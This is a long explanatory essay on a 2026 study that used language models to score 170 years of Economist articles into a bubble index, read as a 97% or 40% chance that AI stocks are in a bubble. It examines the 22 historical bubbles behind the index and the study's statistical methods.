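# The 22 historical financial bubbles behind the London Business School–Cambridge AI bubble index

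## What the study claimed in November 2026

The London Business School–Cambridge bubble index is a monthly measure of how strongly financial journalists warn of bubbles, periods in which an asset's price rises far above what its future earnings justify. Three economists built it: Marco Grotteria, an assistant professor of finance at London Business School, and Afonso Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of the University of Cambridge. They had large language models score articles from about 170 years of *The Economist* for signs of speculation, then compared the resulting series with 22 known bubbles in ten countries. The work made news in November 2026 because of what it implied about AI companies' shares.

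One of the study's three statistical models gives a 97% probability that AI stocks were in a bubble in September 2026, while the other two give about 40%. The 97% is at least as high as the reading for March 2000, the peak of the dot-com boom.

A reading of 97% makes a bubble almost certain, while 40% makes one less likely than not. All three models used the same scored articles but weighted the scores differently, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*. The gap therefore comes from statistical choices rather than different evidence. Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026) cites the Swedish financial outlet EFN's view that even 40% is far above the historical average.

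### How the result became public

Grotteria, Monteiro and Yannelis set out to test whether the financial press can recognise a bubble. Financial writers warn of bubbles constantly, and a reader could reasonably conclude that the warnings carry no information. The AI reading is one result of the test.

They posted their paper on SSRN, an online repository for working papers, and Toby Nangle of the *Financial Times* wrote a column about it. Roush (2026) shared the column on 18 November in *Business journalists and bubbles*, on Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. Nangle reported that press articles imply, on average, a probability of about 20% that a major market collapse will come within six months, around four times the historical frequency. The implied probability never falls below 12% in any month of the 170 years. The Chinese finance portal CFi, in *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫*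 (2026), gave the actual frequency as 5.7%, which would make the average implied probability about three and a half times too high.

The economists call this habit "crying wolf". They still answered their question with a qualified yes, because changes in the level of alarm can be informative even when the level itself is wrong. According to a line Wilkins quotes from the paper, a bubble is much more likely when the intensity of the warnings "rises well above its own history", and Grotteria said in a statement that journalists were now warning more loudly than usual. The reasoning requires the exaggeration to stay fairly steady over 170 years, which is a strong assumption for any magazine.

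On 25 November, a week after the Talking Biz News item, London Business School published its own account, which shifted the emphasis from journalists to AI. In *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, Grotteria and Othen (2026) summarised the research as showing that it is 97% likely that we are in an AI bubble, and that leaders should prepare for a crash. The headline and summary contain at least three separate claims: that a bubble exists, that it is bursting, and that a major collapse will follow. The 97% applies only to the first. It is also a reading for September, so it cannot show whether prices began to fall in November.

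Prices had begun to fall by then, which probably explains the wording. Krugman (2026) wrote in *Pop! Goes the Bubble* on 23 November that investors had started to take warnings about AI valuations much more seriously over the past few weeks. CFi reported four days later that shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, were about 48% below their peak. Anyone who saw the 97% figure during a sell-off could easily take it for a forecast of how the sell-off would end.

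Much of the coverage that followed relied on other news reports, and outlets differed in which figures they included. The Intellectualist (2026), in *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds*, reported the 97% reading alongside two readings of about 40%, which it took from the technology publication Computing. It also warned that none of the figures measures the probability of an imminent crash or a wider downturn. Techkoll reported the same three readings from EFN, which had relied on CNBC. Wilkins, writing for Futurism on 1 December, noted that there were three models but gave only the most alarming result, under a headline about a bubble that may be bursting "at this exact moment".

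### What a bubble is

*What Is an Economic Bubble?* (2026), an explainer from the St. Louis Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, defines a bubble as a situation in which an asset's market price far exceeds its intrinsic value. It adds that it can be hard to tell whether this is happening. Most of the difficulty is in determining the intrinsic value.

Economists usually give those words a precise meaning. In *Confessions of a Repentant Bubble Theorist*, an essay for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Barlevy (2022) defines an asset's fundamental value as the sum of all the dividends it is expected to pay over its lifetime, each divided by one plus the interest an investor could earn between now and the payment date. Later dividends count for less because a dollar in ten years is worth less than a dollar today. There is a bubble of the kind that worries people whenever the asset's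 price is greater than its fundamental value.

This definition doesn't require the price to crash, or even to have risen quickly. An older and more popular usage requires both. The historian Charles Kindleberger, whose 1978 book *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* shaped much later writing on the subject, defined a bubble as a rapid and unsustainable price rise that eventually implodes. *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), another Chicago Fed essay, objects that a rise followed by a fall does not prove the rise was unsustainable, because one event may have pushed demand up and a later, unrelated one may have pushed it down. For example, nearly everyone calls the boom in American house prices before their collapse after 2006 a bubble. But Barlevy cites work by Chodorow-Reich, Guren and McQuade, who argue from the strong recovery since then that real improvements in cities drove much of the original rise,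 even though buyers at the time were also too optimistic.

The economist Robert Shiller emphasized psychology. In his definition, which the St. Louis Fed quoted in a 2015 article, news of rising prices excites investors, and their excitement spreads from person to person, amplifying stories that might justify the prices. An index built from journalism fits this definition far better than it fits the formula, because articles can record contagious enthusiasm and people's worries about it, but they cannot reveal *f*.

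The choice of definition also affects which episodes count. Grotteria, Monteiro and Yannelis name the Savings and Loan crisis, a wave of failures among American mortgage lenders, as one of the bubbles their index picks up. Barlevy describes the same crisis as a rise in risky lending without a rapid rise in the price of any one asset class. It would be hard to call the crisis a bubble under Kindleberger's definition.

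### Why a bubble is hard to see before prices fall

Nobody can look up fundamental value, because it depends on payments far in the future. *Why Bubbles Occur* uses the example of a house, whose value depends on the rents people will pay at that spot in 20, 50 or 100 years. The value of a company in a new industry is even harder to determine.

Suppose a company will pay a dividend of £5 per share next year, and investors require a return of 8% a year. If the dividend grows at a constant rate for ever, the formula reduces to next year's dividend divided by the gap between the required return and the growth rate. A share is then worth £100 if growth is 3%, about £167 if it is 5%, and £250 if it is 6%. If the share trades at £200, an investor who expects 5% growth will see a bubble, while one who expects 6% will see a bargain, and no data available today can settle which of them is right about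 the next half-century.

Researchers who need to date bubbles therefore combine several imperfect signs. Saadaoui (2026), in *When Does Monetary Tightening Deflate a Stock-Market Bubble?*, describes how he and two co-authors did this for US shares. Their main measure compares prices with dividends. They ran a statistical test for episodes of explosive growth in that measure and checked their results against the ratio of prices to long-run average earnings. Saadaoui acknowledges that the measures pick out only "bubble-like" episodes, and he does not claim that anyone can observe fundamental value without error.

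*Why Bubbles Occur* reports a test by Greenwood and colleagues of whether a very steep price rise signals a bubble. They searched US industry data from 1928 to 2012 for cases in which an industry's shares had more than doubled in two years, both in absolute terms and relative to the market. After excluding recoveries from earlier slumps, they had 40 booms. In 21 of them, prices fell by at least 40% within the following two years. In the other 19, prices kept rising, by 46% on average over two years. An investor who sold after every such boom would have avoided a crash about half the time and missed a large gain the other half.

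Barlevy points out that a later collapse does not help a policymaker who must decide during the run-up, and does not show when the price became too high. Experienced observers were still uncertain in November 2026, when AI shares were already falling. Krugman said he was less confident in his verdict on AI than he had been about housing 20 years earlier, because the technology is so new. CFi reported that the finance scholar Owen Lamont, who had not previously believed in an AI bubble, had raised his probability of a bubble in US shares to 70%.

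### Bubble probability, crash probability and the size of a fall

Lamont's 70% and the study's 97% are both estimates of whether a bubble exists. Much of the coverage also treated such numbers as measures of how likely a crash was and how bad it would be, but these are separate quantities, and one can be high while another is low.

Suppose analysts are 90% sure that shares in canal companies are in a bubble. Suppose also that such bubbles tend to last for years, so that a bubble has an 8% chance of ending in a crash in any given six months, while shares that are not in a bubble have a 2% chance of crashing. The chance of a crash in the next six months is then 90% of 8% plus 10% of 2%, or 7.4%. The analysts can be nearly certain of the bubble and still reasonably expect no crash in the next six months.

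In theory, assets can stay overpriced because people will knowingly pay too much for something if they expect to sell it for more. *Why Bubbles Occur* works through the simplest case, in which investors choose between an asset and a safe loan at interest rate *r*. They will hold both only if both earn the same return, so the excess of price over fundamental value must grow at the rate *r*. At 5% interest, an excess of £100 becomes £105 after a year and about £163 after ten. The equation does not determine when a crash will happen. A fixed number of rational traders who agree about everything could not sustain such a bubble, because one of them would end up holding the overpriced asset for good. But if traders hold different beliefs, each can hope to profit at another's expense, and overvaluation becomes plausible again.

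*If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon*, a post in the investment newsletter Klement on Investing, discusses research by Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood into US shares since 1980. The post argues that even an investor who could identify a bubble with certainty should not expect a drastic fall any time soon.

The study's figures measure different things. The 97% and the two readings of about 40% are bubble probabilities. The 20% is an implied crash probability, the average suggested by the wording of articles over 170 years, and the economists themselves consider it exaggerated. The 5.7% is how often a major collapse actually followed within six months. Estimating the chance of a crash by spring 2027 from a bubble probability would also require the share of bubble months that were followed by a crash within six months. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, comes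 closest to supplying that figure in its Chinese-language report *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026), which says crashes followed whenever the index rose above 40% to 50%. If so, the index does have a link to later crashes, and the school's advice to prepare is better supported, but that claim doesn't establish how soon the crashes followed.

A bubble probability also does not measure how far prices would fall. It is the probability that *p* is greater than *f* by any amount. If a share costs £200 and its fundamental value is £160, a return to that value means a loss of 20%. If its fundamental value is £50, the loss is 75%. The price may also not fall at all. If it stayed at £200 while earnings grew at 5% a year, the smaller gap would close in under five years.

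The size of a fall also doesn't determine the harm to everyone else. The Nasdaq-100, an index weighted towards technology companies, fell to a third of its peak in the 12 months after March 2000. Barlevy notes that this did little damage to the financial system, because investors had not borrowed much against technology shares. When house prices fell from 2007, the losses hit banks and other lenders directly, and the recession that began that December lasted more than twice as long as the one in 2001.

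## Which 22 bubbles were used and how they were chosen

Press accounts of the study name only four of its 22 bubbles. Techkoll lists the Railway Mania of the 1840s, the dot-com bubble and the housing boom before the 2008 financial crisis. Wilkins quotes a sentence from the paper that mentions a fourth, the American savings and loan crisis. If the housing boom is the American one, these four cover only two of the ten countries.

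The table gives the dates that price records and standard histories suggest for the four. The study may date them differently.

| Episode | Country | Asset | Start | Peak | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway Mania | Britain | Railway shares | 1843 | August 1845 | 1850 |
| Savings and loan crisis | United States | Mainly commercial property and the loans behind it | About 1982 | About 1985–86 | 1995, when the wave of failures ended |
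| Dot-com bubble | United States | Technology shares | 1995 | March 2000 | October 2002 |
| Housing boom | United States | Houses | Late 1990s | Mid-2006 | Early 2012 |

### Choosing and dating the episodes

CFi describes the 22 as "known" bubbles, which suggests the economists started from episodes that other people had already labelled and did not search price data for new ones. Both approaches are common. *Speculative asset price bubbles*, an online textbook chapter, distinguishes between early-warning systems that use an outside list of bubbles and those that derive the list from the data.

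If the list comes from historians who settled on the episodes decades ago, nobody can have picked them to make the index look good, although the economists still had to decide whose list to use. However, historians write about what interests them and don't select episodes by a uniform rule.

A price rule is easier for other researchers to repeat, but it can give surprising results. Saadaoui's test for explosive growth is one such rule. A similar test, run on the S&P 500 index of large American companies from 1871 to 2010, picks out the late 1920s and the dot-com years, but also the mid-1950s, which hardly anyone remembers as a bubble. An older version of the test finds far fewer episodes in the same data. Choosing a test therefore still involves judgement about what counts as a bubble.

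The dates of the bubbles matter about as much as the list, because the study compares the index in bubble months with the index in normal months. Railway shares, for example, peaked in August 1845 and kept falling until 1850. If the bubble months stop at the peak, a high reading means that journalists were worried while prices were still rising. Extending them to 1850 makes the test much easier, because articles about losses that readers could already see in the share tables would then also count in the index's favor.

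Long episodes could also dominate the results. The rise of the Railway Mania lasted less than three years, while the savings and loan episode lasted about 13 years, measured from deregulation to the last failures. If every month counted equally, the savings and loan crisis would carry more than four times the weight of the railway boom.

### How other catalogues differ

William Quinn and John Turner are financial historians at Queen's University Belfast who surveyed the research in *Bubbles in history*. Their 2020 book *Boom and Bust* is built around episodes that ended in collapse. It covers the share bubbles of 1720 in Paris and London, the Latin American boom of the 1820s, the Railway Mania, the Australian land boom of the 1880s, British bicycle shares in the 1890s and Wall Street in the 1920s. Later chapters cover Japan in the 1980s, the dot-com bubble, the American housing boom and two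 Chinese share booms, which peaked in 2007 and 2015.

*Bubbles and Central Banks* (Brunnermeier and Schnabel, 2015) reviews some of the most prominent bubbles of the past 400 years, starting with Dutch tulips in the 1630s, and focuses on what central banks did about them. The 2014 draft classifies the episodes by type, by the economic conditions in which they arose and by the severity of the crises that followed. Because of its focus on central banks, the paper includes property booms and banking crises that Quinn and Turner leave out, such as the Norwegian crisis of 1899.

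*The Economist* was founded in 1843, so an index built from it cannot use the earliest entries in either catalogue. According to Techkoll, the study's archive runs from 1843 to 2013. Tulips, the bubbles of 1720 and the Latin American boom came before that period, and China's 2015 boom came after it.

The two catalogues agree on the Railway Mania, Wall Street in the 1920s, Japan, the dot-com bubble and American housing. Outside this core, the choice of definition makes a lot of difference:

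- Brunnermeier and Schnabel include the Australian housing boom of 2002–04, which did not end in a crash. Kindleberger's definition, which requires the bubble to implode, would exclude it.
- They also include German shares in 1927, which fell after the central bank forced banks to lend less to speculators. The economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth has argued that German shares were not overpriced at all and that the central bank made a mistake. If he is right, this is a crash without a bubble.
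- British bicycle shares more than tripled in a few months in 1896 and then lost most of their value. They are an easy case under Kindleberger's definition, but they did little damage to the banks, and Brunnermeier and Schnabel omit them.

The savings and loan crisis is the only one of the four named episodes that neither catalogue treats as a bubble. The finance magazine Institutional Investor described the United States as mostly bubble-free between the 1929 crash and the dot-com bubble. Other writers include the crisis in a series of bubbles that they attribute to deregulation and rising debt from the 1980s onward. Brunnermeier and Schnabel give this view some support, finding that lending booms and deregulation often precede or accompany bubbles. But these conditions can also occur without a bubble, so the case for including the crisis depends on what happened to property prices.

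### The Railway Mania

Britain had its first railway boom in the mid-1830s. Shares in new lines soared and then collapsed, and for a while the boom looked like a costly mistake. But many of the lines made money once they opened. By the mid-1840s investors regarded the first boom as a great success, which gave them a good reason to buy during the second.

Borrowing was also cheap. The Bank of England cut its lending rate to 2.5% in September 1844, and harvests had been good. Railway shares roughly doubled, according to *Railway Mania*, an article by the economic forecasting firm FocusEconomics. Parliament, which had to approve every line, authorised about 3,000 miles of new railway in 1845 alone.

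Companies sold their shares in a way that made the boom more attractive and more dangerous. A new railway company typically took a small deposit and collected the rest in instalments, known as calls, as building went on. Someone who put down £5 on a £50 share still owed the company £45, but doubled their money if the share gained £5. When the calls arrived, shareholders who had counted on selling quickly had to find the cash, and many could raise it only by selling other shares.

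Railway share prices peaked in August 1845. The Bank of England raised its rate that October, and by 1850 railway shares had fallen by about two-thirds. Parliament authorised more track in 1846 than in 1845, so construction plans were still growing well after share prices had started falling.

People who bought railway shares in 1845 may not have been irrational. The financial historian Gareth Campbell later compared share prices with the dividends that railways went on to pay. He found that investors had forecast the next few years quite well but had failed to foresee that dividends would fall after that, when new lines competed for traffic. They overpaid by the standard of the fundamental-value formula, but their error was in forecasting the distant dividends, which are the hardest to predict.

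Some contemporaries were sceptical. FocusEconomics quotes *How We Got Up the Glenmutchkin Railway*, W. E. Aytoun's 1845 satire about promoters of a Scottish line. *The Economist* had a stake in the industry because it added "Railway Monitor" to its full title and began regular railway coverage that year. But its founder, James Wilson, warned that autumn that railway building was tying up capital that the rest of British business needed. He was more worried about the country's resources than about share prices, which had already peaked.

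Campbell, Turner and Walker examined newspapers' part in the mania in *The Role of the Media in a Bubble*. They concluded that the press responded to changes in the stock market and mainly supplied factual information. They found no evidence that the tone of the coverage, or the attention given to particular shares, made the mania worse or ended it, though reports of recent events may have influenced prices. If the press was mostly following the market, a rise in press alarm in 1845 would partly repeat what railway share prices already showed.

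The Railway Mania also poses a problem for the index because *The Economist* began regular publication in September 1843, when the boom was already starting. The economists' method measures whether warnings are stronger than usual, and there is almost no earlier record of what was usual. They can compare 1845 with later decades, but only in hindsight.

### The savings and loan crisis

Savings and loan associations, also called thrifts, were American lenders that took deposits and lent the money as mortgages, mostly at interest rates fixed for up to 30 years. This worked well as long as interest rates stayed low. In 1980 and 1981 the Federal Reserve pushed short-term rates close to 20% to stop inflation. Thrifts then had to pay depositors much higher interest, while their old mortgages still earned the same.

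A thrift with $100 million of mortgages at 8% and nearly as much in deposits costing 11% would lose roughly $3 million a year before paying staff. If its owners had $5 million of capital in the business, it would be gone in under two years, even if every borrower paid on time and no asset had been overpriced. A large part of the industry was in roughly this position by 1982.

Congress tried to help the troubled thrifts recover by letting them grow. Laws it passed in 1980 and 1982 raised the federal insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account and allowed thrifts to lend much more on commercial property. Owners who had already lost their capital now had a strong incentive to gamble, because they would keep any profits while the government's insurance fund would cover depositors' losses. The thrift industry's assets grew by more than half between 1982 and 1985.

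Texas had some of the most reckless lending. Thrifts there financed offices, flats and undeveloped land, assuming the oil economy would keep growing. Oil prices collapsed in early 1986, and a tax reform later that year removed breaks that had attracted investors to buildings. Between 1986 and 1995, 1,043 thrifts with more than $500 billion of assets failed. The clean-up cost about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion.

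The best candidate for a bubble here is commercial property in Texas and neighbouring states between about 1982 and 1986. It would be a regional bubble with no single well-known price series, which makes it hard to date. The years before 1982 were mainly an interest-rate squeeze, and those after 1986 were mainly a banking clean-up. If the study's dates include either period, a high index reading may reflect articles about failing lenders and have little to do with speculation. This is a serious risk for any text-based measure, because reports of bank failures and warnings of a bubble can use much of the same language.

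### The housing boom before 2008

The price record is much clearer for housing. The S&P Case-Shiller national index, a standard measure of American house prices, rose about 85% between January 2000 and mid-2006, then fell about 27% by early 2012.

Mortgage lenders had relaxed their standards as prices rose. Many borrowers with poor credit took loans whose payments would jump after two or three years, expecting to refinance before then, which they could do only if the house had gained value. When prices stopped rising, these borrowers could not refinance and more of them defaulted. The resulting forced sales pushed prices down further. Banks had packaged these mortgages into securities and borrowed heavily to hold them, so losses on American houses reached financial institutions around the world.

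As with the railways, the end date depends on what one measures. House prices peaked in 2006, American shares peaked in October 2007, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. House prices did not reach their low until more than three years after that. The fall also varied widely by city, from about 60% in Las Vegas to about 10% in Dallas, so calling this one American bubble is a simplification.

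Spain and Ireland had housing booms in the same years as the United States, and theirs also ended in banking crises. A list covering ten countries could count these booms as one global episode or as several national ones. If it counts them separately, a few years of heavy housing coverage in one magazine would produce several successes for the index. Those successes would not be independent, because they would all stem from the same worldwide credit conditions and often from the same articles.

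In a May 2002 survey of capitalism, *The Economist* noted that a growing number of economists had turned against the extreme version of efficient-market theory, which holds that bubbles do not happen. A year later the magazine forecast that house prices would fall in the United States, Britain, Australia and several other countries. In June 2005 it called the worldwide rise in house prices "the biggest bubble in history". American prices peaked about a year later.

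Of the three histories, this one probably best supports the idea that the press can recognise a bubble, because the magazine identified the right asset before its price turned. The forecast was less useful as a guide to action. American house prices kept rising for three years after it was made in 2003, and at their low in 2012 they were still roughly at their 2003 level. Australian prices never crashed, so the warning there counts as correct only if houses were overpriced in 2003 and a bubble doesn't have to end in a crash.

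### Selection by hindsight

The legal scholar Erik Gerding observes that after a crash, everyone claims to have known all along that the boom was a bubble. John Williams, then president of the San Francisco Fed, complained in the bank's *Bubbles Tomorrow and Bubbles Yesterday, but Never Bubbles Today?* that some economists will admit to past bubbles and worry about future ones, but will never find one in the present. In both cases, people apply the label after prices fall. A list of "known" bubbles is therefore likely to leave out booms that never collapsed, and it may leave out booms that recovered.

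The British railway boom of the 1830s is a good example of the second group. It was about half the size of the 1840s mania, and most histories of speculation barely mention it, even though its first phase ended in a collapse. It predates the archive of *The Economist*, which begins in 1843, but similar later booms could easily be missing from the 22.

Such omissions could make the index look either better or worse than it is. Months outside the 22 episodes presumably count as normal, so if *The Economist* warned strongly during a boom that never collapsed, those warnings would count against the index. That is fair if prices were justified, but not if the boom was a real bubble that deflated slowly.

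More worryingly, press coverage may help determine which booms become famous. For example, the press might warn loudly about six of ten real bubbles and miss the other four. Historians working largely from newspapers might then remember five of the bubbles it warned about and only one of those it missed. A researcher who tested the press on the six remembered bubbles would find that it caught five of them, or 83%, when it caught only 60% of all ten.

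The investment boom of the 1860s shows how this could happen. British railway builders and financiers raised huge sums through new and complicated financial arrangements. Walter Bagehot, who edited *The Economist* from 1861, missed the boom, as did other leading financial writers. They recognised it only after the discount house Overend, Gurney failed in 1866 and a crisis hit railway securities the following year. Modern historians have written surprisingly little about the boom, despite writing a great deal about the panic of 1866. The 22 bubbles may not include it.

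The magazine has also influenced the episodes' fame more directly. The title of *'The Greatest Bubble in History'*, a study of railway share prices in the 1840s, echoes *The Economist*, which in 2008 called the Railway Mania arguably the greatest bubble in history. The source of the warnings and the source of the list are therefore not fully independent, although one remark did not make the mania famous and nobody seriously doubts that railway shares boomed and crashed.

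Foreign bubbles may receive too little coverage to move the index. The archive has nearly 796,000 articles, or about 390 a month. A property boom in a small country might raise coverage of that country from two articles a month to six, which would hardly change an average over the whole magazine. The index could then miss the bubble even if all six articles described it perfectly. It could also appear to detect the bubble by accident if the boom coincided with a panic in London or New York. Separate readings for each country would help, but in some months they would rely on very few articles.

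In the sentence that Wilkins quotes, Grotteria, Monteiro and Yannelis say the index identifies "many" historical bubbles, so they don't claim it identifies all of them. That doesn't answer the objection about hindsight, which they could address by running the same comparison on episodes chosen by a fixed price rule, including booms that never crashed, and counting only the months before each peak.

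## How newspaper articles became a bubble probability

Comparing an index with past bubbles is only useful if the index measures what journalists wrote at the time. To build theirs, Grotteria, Monteiro and Yannelis filtered the archive of *The Economist* for articles about financial markets, had a language model score each one, combined the scores into a monthly series, and fed the results into three statistical models. Choices at every stage could change the final probability. Press accounts only outline these choices, and they don't name the language model or quote its instructions.

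### Filtering and scoring the articles

According to Wilkins, the language model flagged about 468,000 of the 796,000 articles as "containing substantive discussions of financial markets". That is 59% of the archive, or about 230 articles a month, which is a lot for a magazine that also covers politics, science and books. The filter may have been loose, and the early *Economist*, which gave so much of its space to trade and banking, may also have raised the share.

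Filtering helps because the magazine's mix of subjects changed. Without the filter, a bigger books section could make the stock market seem calmer than it was. For example, the magazine might have run 200 articles in one month of 1850, 160 of them about finance, and 400 in one month of 1990, 180 of them about finance. If 20 articles in each month warned about speculation, the warnings would have halved as a share of all articles, from 10% to 5%, but barely changed as a share of financial articles, from 12.5% to 11%.

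The language model then gave each remaining article several scores. CFi lists four kinds of language the model identified: excessive speculation, worries about valuations, warnings from regulators, and euphoria among investors. The implied crash probability, which led to the "crying wolf" finding, presumably comes from this stage too, because it depends on the articles' wording.

The economist Leland Bybee had already used a language model and a simple scoring method to turn old news into a record of economic expectations. He told the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business that he took about 300 *Wall Street Journal* articles from each month and gave their headlines one by one to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. He asked whether each headline pointed to an increase or a decrease in, for example, industrial production, with "uncertain" as a third option. He then combined the answers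 into a monthly series.

Bybee wanted the model's own forecast, but an index of journalists' warnings has to measure how worried the journalist was. A language model might predict a fall after reading a report of record share prices, even if the journalist who wrote it was cheerful. A small change in the wording of the instructions could therefore turn a measure of press opinion into a measure of the model's opinion.

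Older text indexes mostly count words, which gives the wrong result for an article with a headline such as "Why this is not a bubble". Language models handle negation and context better. Mavillonio, Borgioli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring sentiment news with transformer-based language models* by having 444 people rate 588 financial news articles as positive, neutral or negative. The language-model scores agreed with the human ratings more closely than word-count scores did. This is good evidence for scoring news with language models, but deciding whether news is good or bad is easier than deciding how strongly an article warns of a bubble. A similar test of the bubble index would need raters who can understand financial articles from the 1840s.

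Euphoria is probably the hardest of the four categories to interpret. An article could score high on it either by warning that investors have become irrational or by claiming that they can't lose money. If the index counts both kinds of article, it partly measures the boom itself, and a high reading doesn't show that journalists recognised a bubble.

To produce the implied crash probability, the language model usually has to supply a number that the article's author never had in mind, because most articles about markets don't discuss the chance of a collapse in the next six months. If the model tends to avoid numbers close to zero, the probability will look high every month. Some of the 12% floor under the monthly readings may therefore come from the model rather than the articles. The economists could test this by asking people to estimate the probability implied by a sample of the same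 articles.

### From article scores to a monthly series

Averaging many scores removes much of the random error. If the error in a single article's score is typically 20 points on a scale of 100, and the errors are independent, the error in an average of 230 articles should be about 1.3 points. But the errors can't be independent, because articles from the same month discuss the same events and one language model scores them all. If the correlation between the errors of any two articles were 0.05, the typical error in the average would be about 4.7 points, and adding more articles would hardly reduce it.

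Averaging also leaves a single strong warning with almost no effect. If the magazine's June 2005 article warning about house prices scored 100 and the other 229 articles that month averaged 18, the warning would have raised the monthly average by less than 0.4 points. Such an index responds when the tone changes across many articles, and it can miss an early warning from one well-informed writer.

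Researchers can reduce this problem by giving prominent items more weight. In *When the crowd speaks*, Wagner and Metzler built an index of small investors' mood from Reddit posts, giving more weight to posts with more votes and comments. An index built from magazine articles could similarly give extra weight to cover stories.

The economists' main claim is about warnings that rise well above their own history, so they also need to measure how far each month is from normal. The usual measure is the z-score, which is the month's value minus the historical average, divided by the standard deviation (the typical distance from that average). If alarm averages 20 points with a standard deviation of 2, a month at 26 has a z-score of 3, which is very unusual.

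The result depends on which period each reading is compared with. Wagner and Metzler compare each reading with the past year, which makes sense for moods that change from day to day but would work badly for a bubble that lasts several years. If alarm jumped from 20 to 26 and stayed there, 26 would soon count as normal in a one-year comparison, and the warning would disappear while prices were still rising. Using all 170 years avoids this, but then the reading for 1929 partly depends on articles from 2008.

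### Extending the series to September 2026

The archive that Techkoll describes ends in 2013, almost 13 years before the reading that made the news. Sputnik reports that the economists extrapolated the index to September 2026 but does not explain how.

The 97% reading for September 2026 can't simply have come from running a model forward from 2013, because in models of this kind the influence of old data fades every month. If 95% of the index's distance from its average carried over from one month to the next, less than 0.1% of the distance at the end of 2013 would be left 153 months later, and the model would forecast an ordinary month. Even if 99% carried over, only about a fifth would remain. The reading therefore requires newer data, and Grotteria's statement that journalists are now warning more loudly than usual suggests that the data were newer articles.

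Those articles could be later issues of *The Economist* or could come from other publications. Either way, the economists had to join two sets of texts, and a careless join can make alarm appear to rise when it hasn't. For example, alarm might average 20 points in the old archive and 24 in the new source, which carries more market commentary, with a standard deviation of 2 in both. A month at 26 would then be three standard deviations above the old archive's average but only one above the new source's.

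Researchers usually handle a change of source by scoring both sources over a shared period and adjusting one series to match the other. Without that overlap, nobody can tell a real rise in alarm from an effect of the new source. Whether this was done is perhaps the most important missing detail for the AI result, because the whole AI boom happened after 2013. The index's accuracy on the older archive can't show whether the two series were joined correctly.

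### The dynamic factor model

Sputnik identifies the model behind the 97% figure as a dynamic factor model. Such models start from the idea that several series rise and fall together because something unobserved is driving them all. Here the series would be the monthly scores for speculation, valuation worries and so on. In its general form, the model has two equations. The first describes score *i* in month *t*:

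*x*ᵢₜ = *λ*ᵢ *h*ₜ + *e*ᵢₜ

Here *x* is the score, measured in standard deviations from its average, and *h* is the hidden factor, which is the same for every score. The loading *λ* is how strongly that score responds to the factor, and *e* is noise that affects only that score. If valuation worries have a loading of 0.9 and the factor rises by 2, the model predicts that the valuation score will rise by 1.8.

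The other equation links the factor to its own past:

*h*ₜ = *φ* *h*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ

*φ*, normally between 0 and 1, is the share of last month's level that carries over, and *u* is whatever is new this month. A high *φ* means the factor changes slowly.

A computer searches for the loadings, the value of *φ* and the amounts of noise that best fit the historical scores. It can then estimate the factor month by month. Each month, it predicts the factor from the previous month's estimate, compares the prediction with the new scores and partly corrects it. Scores with high loadings and little noise influence the correction most.

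The hidden factor is whatever best explains why the scores move together, and nothing in these equations ties it to bubbles. It might be speculation or general anxiety about money, such as the fear that follows bank failures.

The factor isn't a probability either, and it doesn't even have natural units. Doubling it and halving all the loadings would fit the scores equally well. Researchers need a further step to turn it into a number between 0 and 1, and a common choice is the logistic formula:

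*P*ₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a* − *b* *h*ₜ))

The constant *a* sets the probability in an average month, when *h* is zero, and *b* controls how steeply the probability climbs as the factor rises. Another option is to assume the world switches between a calm state and a bubble state, and estimate the chance of being in each. The press accounts do not report which method the economists used.

Researchers must also decide whether the estimate for a past month may use articles published later. In 2001 journalists wrote a lot about ruined technology investors, and those articles could raise the estimated factor for March 2000. The estimate for September 2026 had hardly any later articles to use. A fair comparison would estimate the factor for each month using only articles published by then.

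### How the same scores can give 97% and 40%

The press accounts describe the other two models only as alternatives that weight the scores differently. Different weights alone can produce a gap as large as the one in the study. The table shows this with invented numbers for a single month.

| Score | Standard deviations above average | Weight in a factor model | Weight in a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
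| Speculation | 3.2 | 45% | 25% |
| Valuation worries | 3.0 | 45% | 25% |
| Regulators' warnings | 0.2 | 5% | 25% |
| Investor euphoria | −0.3 | 5% | 25% |
| **Weighted total** | | 2.79 | 1.53 |
| **Bubble probability** | | 97% | 40% |

Both columns use the same logistic formula, with *a* = −5 and *b* = 3. In this example, the factor model relies on speculation and valuation worries because those two scores moved closely together in the past. The plain average gives half its weight to two scores that are close to normal.

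The choice between the two columns depends on what real bubbles look like. If regulators nearly always speak up in bubbles and investors nearly always become euphoric, the ordinary scores for both are good evidence against a bubble, and 40% is closer to the truth. If those scores have always been erratic, they should count for little, as they do in the factor model.

The example assumes that the scores have been at these levels for a long time. If they have not, the factor's dependence on its own past affects the result. Suppose each month's estimate is 80% last month's estimate and 20% new information. If the scores jumped from normal to the levels in the table and stayed there, the bubble probability would be only 3% after one month, 76% after six months and 94% after a year. A model that ignored past estimates would give 97% immediately. A slow-moving factor model would therefore give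 a very high probability only after many months of high scores, not after a single frightening week in the markets.

The disagreement in the study is larger than it looks in percentages. A 97% probability means odds of about 32 to 1 in favour of a bubble, while 40% means odds of 2 to 3. If all three models started from the same base rate, the articles count as nearly 50 times stronger evidence under the dynamic factor model than under the other two.

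The economists could test each model on bubbles they had not used to build it. That would be a better way to choose between the three results than averaging them, which gives 59%, or siding with the two models that agree. The two models with lower results might share most of their assumptions, in which case their agreement adds little evidence beyond what one of them provides alone.

### Whether the 22 bubbles fitted the models or tested them

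Techkoll describes one test, which counts how often the index was higher during one of the 22 bubbles than in a normal month. The economists could have run this test on an index that they had built without looking at those bubbles. But converting the index into a bubble probability requires an assumption about how the level of alarm relates to the existence of a bubble, and the 22 episodes are the obvious source for one. The economists may therefore have used the list both to test the index and to derive the probability, but the press accounts do not make this clear.

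If the economists used the 22 bubbles only for testing, the probability must rest on another assumption, such as that the press switches between two states. "Bubble" is then their name for the state in which the press is unusually alarmed. A reading of 97% would mean that the press is almost certainly in that state, and the comparison with the 22 episodes would be real evidence for calling that state a bubble.

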